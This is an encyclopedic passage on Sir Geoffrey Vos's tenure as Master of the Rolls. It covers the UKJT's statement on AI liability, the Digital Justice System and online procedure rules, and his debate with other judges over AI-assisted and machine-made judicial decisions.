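The UKJT began work on AI in December 2024. In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls to the LawTech UK Conference*, given in March 2025, Vos (2025) gave three reasons for it: businesses did not know when they might be liable, there were calls for new regulation, and similar projects had started in the EU and the United States. His EU example was the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's breach of duty had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission had announced a month before the speech that it was withdrawing the proposal.

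Matthew Lavy, one of the four barristers behind the 2019 statement, led the drafting. The taskforce consulted on a draft from 14 January to 13 February 2026 and published the final text in July. The text covers unintended harm, but not intellectual property, data protection or the use of AI by public authorities. It treats autonomy as the defining feature of AI, meaning that users cannot fully predict or control what the system produces.

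The drafters concluded that English law did not need a special liability regime for AI. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, by Whittaker, a member of the expert group they consulted, explains the reasoning. Companies that build and supply AI will mostly divide the risk among themselves by contract. Otherwise the main route to liability is negligence, which makes people liable for foreseeable harm if they owed the victim a duty of care and were careless. On this approach, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable, and so is the developer of an application with a narrow purpose. The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose system on which others build, is usually not liable for uses it could not have foreseen.

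By contrast, the drafters thought it "highly likely" that a developer or the business deploying a system would be liable for what the system did autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable, as Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports. Developers would seldom be liable for deliberate misuse by an outsider unless the system was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse.

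An AI system is not a legal person, so employers cannot be liable for its wrongs in the way they are for an employee's. They can be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. Professionals may be negligent if they rely on AI output without checking it, or if they fail to use AI when a competent colleague would have done so. In a speech in March 2024, Vos had anticipated claims over the negligent use of AI, according to DAC Beachcroft.

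The paper identifies one clear gap, in the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Under the Act, someone injured by a defective product can claim without proving that anyone was careless. But the Act applies to goods, and software on its own probably does not count, so a person hurt by a faulty robot may have an easier claim than a person hurt by faulty software. The Law Commission plans to review the Act.

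Lawyers mostly welcomed the work, with reservations. Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026) called the draft optimistic. In March the Law Society welcomed the project but said the law needed more clarity (Cross, 2026, *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms*). The final version partly addressed these concerns. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) lists the additions, including a fuller treatment of causation, which is hard to prove when nobody can see how a system reached its output. Where several parties' failures combine to cause one injury, a claimant might need to show only that each failure contributed materially to it. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* still placed application developers in a "squeezed middle". Lavy accepted that some situations would be difficult, but told Legal IT Insider (*AI liability clarified?*) that English law had "long been capable of rising to the challenges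 of novel technologies".

Vos discussed the statement in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* in Sydney in August 2026. He argued that commercial parties would choose a legal system that made clear who would pay if AI went wrong (Vos, 2026). He said, for example, that companies that market chatbot "friends" to teenagers may well be liable if they do not take enough care over how the bot responds to questions about self-harm. He thought the position elsewhere was less clear. American courts disagree about whether the constitutional right to free speech protects AI developers from claims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, but Vos said the complexities over what counts as a "product" were likely to produce "the very antithesis of legal certainty".

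This comparison makes English law look better than it is. Few AI cases have reached the English courts, so the English position rests largely on the opinion of the barristers who wrote the statement. The EU directive is complex, but it lets some people harmed by software claim compensation without proving fault, which English law probably does not.

### Judges on the taskforce

The UKJT's legal statements are not binding, and Trowers & Hamlins' *UKJT issues legal statement on the status of cryptoassets and smart contracts* noted that Vos recognised this in his foreword to the first one. According to Richmond and Recker, he also had no doubt that courts would later rule on some of the points in it. That made it awkward to have a serving judge as chair. As Master of the Rolls, Vos presided over the Civil Division of the Court of Appeal, where an appeal about cryptoassets or AI might well end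 up. Anyone arguing there against a UKJT statement could reasonably have wondered whether the court had already decided the point. Trowers & Hamlins took the 2019 statement as a sign that senior judges were willing to use the common law flexibly, so at least some readers saw it as more than the opinion of four barristers.

The method provides some protection because barristers write the answers, outsiders comment on them, and any judge is free to reject the result. But in November 2025, two months before the AI consultation opened, Vos said the statement might conclude that English law was "well equipped to deal with harms caused by AI". He also hoped it would be an example of "English law jurisdictional leadership". It would have been better if the chair had waited, though the drafters may well have reached the same view independently.

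### The International Jurisdiction Taskforce

English law cannot settle every legal question about digital assets, because blockchains operate across borders. If a token is property under English law but not in the country where an exchange becomes insolvent, its owner may still lose it. In July 2025 Vos set up the International Jurisdiction Taskforce (IJT), which he chaired, to look for common ground between the legal systems that international businesses use most. LawtechUK lists members from the UK, the United States, France, Singapore, Japan, Australia and the EU, among them the Chief Justice of Singapore and the general counsel of the European Central Bank.

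The IJT is meant to be quicker and more practical than the large international bodies that draft model laws, and it does not tell regulators what to do. In February 2026 it published a comparison of how its members' legal systems treat digital assets. It then chose four subjects and has published a scoping paper on each: what counts as control of an asset, when a transfer is effective and protects an honest buyer, when a token is itself the asset and when it only represents a claim to something else, and how to keep customers' assets separate if the firm holding them fails. It is still a long way from getting countries to change their laws.

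### The European Law Institute

Vos also held office in the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent non-profit body founded in 2011 with its secretariat in Vienna. Unlike the UKJT, which describes existing law, ELI drafts principles and model rules for what European law could become. Vos was its Second Vice-President until he was elected First Vice-President in March 2025, a post he took up that September. ELI's *Executive Committee* page still listed him in August 2026. The committee is ELI's administrative body, so sitting on it does not mean that he drafted the institute's projects.

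In Sydney, Vos took his account of EU product liability from a supplement on defective software that the European Law Institute (ELI) had published in June 2026. The supplement describes three ways a supplier of digital services might be strictly liable. Vos presented them as ELI's view, not his own, and used them to show how uncertain EU law was.

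## Master of the Rolls, 2021–2026: digital courts and artificial intelligence

### The powers of the office

In January 2021 Vos became Master of the Rolls, an office that dates back to at least the thirteenth century. The Master of the Rolls presides over the Civil Division of the Court of Appeal, organises its judges' work and hears some of its most important cases. Since 2002 the holder has also been Head of Civil Justice. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Master of the Rolls announces forthcoming retirement from the judiciary* (2026) lists the bodies Vos chaired, including the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules of the civil courts; the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil justice system as a whole; and the new Online Procedure Rule Committee (OPRC).

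The Master of the Rolls does not control the courts' budget and cannot change laws passed by Parliament. Even practice directions, the detailed instructions that supplement the court rules, need a minister's approval. In the Ministry of Justice's *194th Update* (2026), for example, Vos amended two pilot schemes for online claims and the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, approved the changes. He had to lobby for anything larger. He told Inglese in 2024 that he had been making the case for digital justice to the Treasury, and added, "I think it's getting through."

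Vos argued that access to justice could not be delivered without technology. In *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, a speech at the Old Bailey (Vos, 2026), he pointed out that the civil courts took their present form in 1873, when justice was mostly for people who could pay for it. Today everyone expects it. He put the number of disputes in England and Wales at some 15 million a year, and said judges and lawyers using traditional methods could deal with only a fraction of them.

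### The Digital Justice System

Vos's answer was the Digital Justice System, which was meant to connect services that already existed, though its name misled people. Vos (2024), in *The Future of Courts*, said he did not plan to extend the courts' own websites to cover the whole period before a claim, an idea that Lord Briggs, a senior judge, and Richard Susskind, who writes on legal technology, had promoted in 2016. New Law Journal's *Digital justice ‘misunderstood’* quotes him calling his system "the exact antithesis" of a vast government platform. Hausfeld's *Digital justice and AI* describes the three-tier funnel he had in mind.

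A decorator whose customer refused to pay a £3,000 bill, for example, would begin by describing the problem online. Software, probably using AI, would work out what kind of dispute it was and direct her to reliable information and advice. At the second tier, she and the customer would try to settle through an online service. Some disputes would go to an ombudsman, but hers would probably go to a mediator, perhaps helped by an AI system that suggested a compromise. If they still disagreed, the service would send the information they had already entered to the online court, where a judge would decide.

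Much of this already exists, but the parts are not connected. The decorator can sue through Online Civil Money Claims, and a separate portal handles hundreds of thousands of personal injury claims a year. In his foreword to the Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Inclusion Framework and Pre-Action Model for the Digital Justice System* (2025), Vos wrote that research showed most people's biggest difficulty was finding the right service. The services also need a common data format, or the decorator will have to re-enter everything at each tier.

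### Churchill v Merthyr Tydfil

The funnel also depends on people using its second tier. For almost twenty years lawyers had assumed that a court could not make them do so, because the Court of Appeal had said in *Halsey v Milton Keynes* (2004) that forcing unwilling parties to mediate would obstruct their right of access to a court.

Vos dealt with this in *Churchill v Merthyr Tydfil County Borough Council*, decided in November 2023. James Churchill claimed that Japanese knotweed had spread to his property from the council's land. The council asked the court to pause the case because he had not used its complaints procedure, and the first judge thought that *Halsey* obliged him to refuse. Vos gave the Court of Appeal's judgment, and Lord Justice Birss and the Lady Chief Justice, Lady Carr, agreed with it. He held that the remark in *Halsey* had not been necessary to that decision and so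 did not bind later courts.

A judge can therefore order the parties to try to settle, or pause the case while they do. The order must not damage the essence of their right to a hearing, and it must be a proportionate way of settling the dispute fairly, quickly and at reasonable cost. Vos declined to set fixed criteria beyond these. He did not pause Churchill's case, because by then there was little point.

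The government was already planning compulsory mediation for small claims, and *Churchill* gave the policy a firmer legal basis. Under a pilot that began in May 2024, the court automatically refers many small claims to mediation. The decorator would probably have to try mediation under this pilot, which the Ministry of Justice (2026) was still amending in April 2026. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee added the wider power to the court rules in October 2024.

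An order to negotiate helps only when the parties have something to negotiate. In Gatehouse Chambers' *Change is coming to an (online) County Court (probably not) near you* (2026), the barrister Adam Smith-Roberts found it odd that the new online rules start with possession claims, in which landlords try to recover their property. Tenants are often afraid to agree to leave, because the local council may then decide that they made themselves homeless intentionally and refuse to house them.

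### What the OPRC produced

The OPRC's powers come from the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022. Three senior judges sit on the committee, with experts in law, technology and advice for the public. For each kind of case it covers, its rules must require people to start the case online, and can allow the whole case to be decided online. The rules can also cover steps before a claim, by providing for a settlement service to send its data to a court and for the court to consider whether someone tried to settle online.

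However, the committee can make rules only for the kinds of case that the government specifies. It began meeting in June 2023 but got its first powers on 30 April 2025, for property cases and for the division of money in family cases. That July it consulted on standards for services outside the courts. The committee reported that respondents supported the vision but wanted more clarity and proportionality. A year later, its *Statement on future priorities and next steps* (2026) said that the standards would become a voluntary code of practice. Private services can ignore a voluntary code, but the committee has suggested that it may one day require services to comply before they can connect to the courts' systems.

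The core Online Procedure Rules came into force on 7 September 2026, and the first pilots opened on 29 September at the county courts in Bradford, Huddersfield and Wandsworth. A fourth, at Caernarfon, was due to follow on 15 October. *First pilots under Online Procedure Rules go live* (Hilborne, 2026) describes a service that takes a landlord through a possession claim in about 30 screens, including one on attempts to mediate. Only social landlords can use it so far, and their solicitors must stay on the older system. The old rules still govern appeals and enforcement (*Possession rules move online*, New Law Journal, 2026).

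Ministers had also authorised work on extending the committee's powers to money claims, damages claims and employment tribunals, with a start envisaged for August 2026 (LexisNexis (2026)). The committee's July statement did not mention this. After almost six years under Vos, the new rules applied in a handful of county courts. He had most wanted to help individuals without lawyers, but the first people to start claims under the rules were landlords.

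### Delay and people without the internet

Vos gave evidence to the House of Commons Justice Committee in March 2025, and that July the committee called the county court "dysfunctional". Small claims were taking about a year on average to reach a hearing, and larger ones nearly a year and a half. The committee criticised the courts' reliance on paper, which supports Vos's argument, but it also found staff shortages and decaying buildings, which online rules will not fix.

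Smith-Roberts doubted that a new case management system would change much unless the county court also got more staff to run it. He noted that the programme seemed to be funded only until April 2027, although the full rollout was planned for that summer. The Law Society's president, Mark Evans, welcomed the pilots but said that technology was no substitute for investment, especially in legal aid. Ministers shared Vos's aim. *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* (Rose, 2026) reports Sackman as saying that the courts could not stay "stuck in the analogue age" while City law firms used the latest AI.

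A digital system may also shut out people who have no internet access or cannot use it confidently. The OPRC accepted in its 2025 consultation paper that online services risked reinforcing old barriers or creating new ones. In reply, Vos and his committee pointed mainly to the Act and to the committee's draft inclusion framework. Under the Act, where the rules require people to act online, anyone without a lawyer may use paper instead. In the possession pilots, the court uploads the paper forms. The draft framework asks services to offer help by phone or in person and to write for a reading age of 9 to 11.

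The right to use paper is secure, but it covers only court proceedings. Only the framework covers the advice and settlement services at the first two tiers, and the committee cannot enforce it against private companies. A tenant who cannot use the internet can still defend a claim on paper, but may miss the help that was meant to keep the dispute out of court.

### Vos on AI, 2022–2026

Vos was discussing AI in the courts before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Legal Futures reported that, in a lecture to the Society for Computers and Law in March 2022, he predicted that people would become comfortable with AI deciding their cases if they could appeal to a human judge. That October, he told a meeting of commercial judges in Sydney that AI would pick out the relevant precedents, make sense of large amounts of data and help parties settle.

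The judiciary of England and Wales issued its first guidance on AI in December 2023. The guidance lets judges use AI but requires them to check the accuracy of its output. They must not put private information into a public chatbot, and should treat anything they type there as published to the world. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) announced the October 2025 version, which has more on bias and on hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems sometimes produce.

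In March 2024 Vos told lawyers in Manchester that using AI was "unlikely to be optional" for them, and showed an AI-generated picture of himself sitting in a high-tech court (New Law Journal's *Judges must get to grips with AI* (2024)). He was more hesitant about letting AI decide cases. In *The Digital Justice System* (Vos, 2025), he recalled that a year earlier he had been "frightened" even to suggest that AI might make decisions. He had already suggested it in 2022, but after ChatGPT the idea was no longer hypothetical. By October 2025 he was saying that the debate about AI and judicial decisions "must start now" (Solicitor News' *Master of the Rolls warns*). He returned to the subject in most of his major speeches of 2026. In the last of them, the Lehane lecture in Sydney that August, he also discussed liability for AI.

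### Use AI and check it

Vos's first argument in Sydney was that lawyers and judges have no choice but to adopt AI. It saves hours of drudgery on summaries, chronologies, transcripts and basic research. Litigants already use it, and Vos said almost all of them asked a chatbot about their problem before consulting a lawyer. A profession that refused to use it would look self-serving and lose the public's trust. His condition was that a human must check everything AI produces before anyone relies on it.

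He thought AI was already improving access to justice. His colleagues had found that the court documents of people without lawyers were generally better than before. Inside Housing's *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order* gives an example from December 2026, in which two social housing tenants who could not afford lawyers won their appeal with the help of AI legal software. But AI also lets people turn a pile of documents into an arguable claim for free. Vos expected many more claims as a result, and said the courts would need AI to process them.

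### No machine-made decisions without consent

Vos believed that machine-made decisions were coming and that many people would want them for small disputes. He often cited eBay, which is said to resolve 60 million disputes a year, 90 per cent of them without human intervention. He expected courts to start by using machines for calculations, such as damages for personal injury. Arbitration had already gone further by December 2025, when the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes, which drafts an award for a human arbitrator to review. Vos saw no objection in principle to businesses agreeing to this.

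He objected to courts imposing such decisions on people. In his Edinburgh lecture *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026), he explained why judicial decisions differ from others. A government may use AI to work out your pension, because you can challenge the result before a judge, but the judge's final decision is your last chance to assert your rights. He argued that people should give up a human decision only with fully informed consent, and only after Parliament has debated the question and changed the law.

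He also relied on article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal". In February 2026 he said it was by no means clear that a machine could be one, and by August he thought it probably never could, though he acknowledged that some people disagreed. He said little about why a machine could not be independent or impartial. The point about the last chance is the better argument, since it would hold even if a machine were fairer than most judges.

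Consent may protect people less than Vos hoped. He predicted in Edinburgh that agreeing to a machine's decision would "rapidly become automatic", because it would be so much quicker and cheaper. Someone who would otherwise wait a year for a judge may agree to avoid the wait, not because they trust the machine. Consent will not mean much unless the human courts are reasonably fast too.

Vos said he had most difficulty with the line between a machine that assists a judge and one that decides. Research tools used by lawyers can also answer the question the judge is supposed to answer. He thought that if such a tool gave a judge 1,000 recommended decisions, pressure of time and money would inevitably lead the judge to approve them. The judge would still be formally responsible, but nobody would have consented to a machine-made decision. This is also a problem for his first argument, which depends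 on humans continuing to check.

### Andrew Bell's objections

Vos aimed much of the Sydney lecture at his host, Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, who calls his own approach to AI "relatively conservative". Bell's court has barred lawyers from using generative AI to write affidavits and witness statements since early 2025. Vos listed nine of Bell's concerns:

- poor or outdated training data
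- bias built into algorithms
- failures of the algorithms
- confidentiality and data protection
- cyber-security
- hallucinations
- the confidence with which a chatbot answers, and the ease with which it changes its answer when challenged
- sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear
- users' ignorance of how the system works, which nobody can fully see into

Vos replied that the systems were at an early stage and improving very quickly. He called the argument from hallucinations "entirely flawed", because a lawyer who files a false citation is to blame whether it came from a chatbot or a pupil barrister. He said that leaks of confidential information were mostly the fault of the people who typed it in, and that cyber-security was a problem for everyone who works online. He noted that humans are biased too, and warned against holding AI to a higher standard than people.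 In his own daily use, he found the quality of the output "generally remarkable".

These are good answers on confidentiality and false citations, but they are weaker on the last three items in the list. A judge can check whether a case exists much more easily than whether a fluent summary has left out an important fact, or whether a chatbot's answer has been shaped by the view the judge already held. The comparison with human bias also overlooks that a fault in a widely used system could affect thousands of cases in the same way, whereas one judge's prejudice affects only that judge's cases. Vos suspected that he and Bell agreed on more than they disagreed on, and he too was cautious about machine-made decisions.

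### Lord Sumption and Lord Sales

Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court judge, argued in the Daily Telegraph in 2026 that AI should never replace judges. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports his reasons: judging calls for empathy and moral response as well as logic, and losing parties will accept a decision less readily from a machine. He thought AI was useful for managing large volumes of material, but expected ministers to be disappointed by the gains.

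Lord Sales, the deputy president of the Supreme Court, was more open to experiment. In a speech that November, reported in *Sales* (Hilborne, 2026), he noted that people can already waive their article 6 rights if they do so voluntarily and are properly informed. He also suggested that AI might make the first decision on matters such as planning or welfare, subject to review by a human court. That model would not depend on consent, because article 6 already allows specialist officials to decide such matters if a court supervises them properly.

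Vos worried mainly that AI could erode the skills of lawyers and judges. Junior lawyers learn judgment by reading cases and making bad points, and judges keep theirs by researching and writing. If machines take over that work, there may be nobody left who can check them. He therefore thought some lawyers might have to train without AI.

### Retirement and succession

Vos announced in January 2026 that he would retire on 31 October, and the announcement mentioned no new post. Lady Carr called him "a tireless advocate for a modern and digitised civil justice system". His successor was Sir Colin Birss, who had sat with him in *Churchill*. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Sir Colin Birss appointed Master of the Rolls* records that Birss had been Deputy Head of Civil Justice, Chancellor of the High Court and the judiciary's lead judge for AI.

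After writing a judgment, Birss uploads it to the judiciary's secure chatbot to look for inconsistencies, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). He has also said that judges use AI to suggest changes that would anonymise a judgment, and that judges can reject those suggestions (New Law Journal, *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench*, 2026).

Three weeks before Vos retired, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which described its approach as "cautious but positive" and said that AI would support judges' decisions but not replace them. Rose (2026) adds in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that judges may use only approved tools, and that the responsible judge must review and approve every output. Pilots had tested how much human checking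 the tools needed. Vos doubted that such checking would continue at high volumes, so the rule will be hardest to keep if AI spreads as widely as he expected.

Birss said that as Master of the Rolls he wanted to work out how to keep civil justice accessible to individuals and small businesses, which was also Vos's stated aim. Vos welcomed AI tools, but some judges are struggling to cope with claims that people without lawyers have drafted with them, and Birss has already suggested a strict page limit (Rose (2026), in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*).
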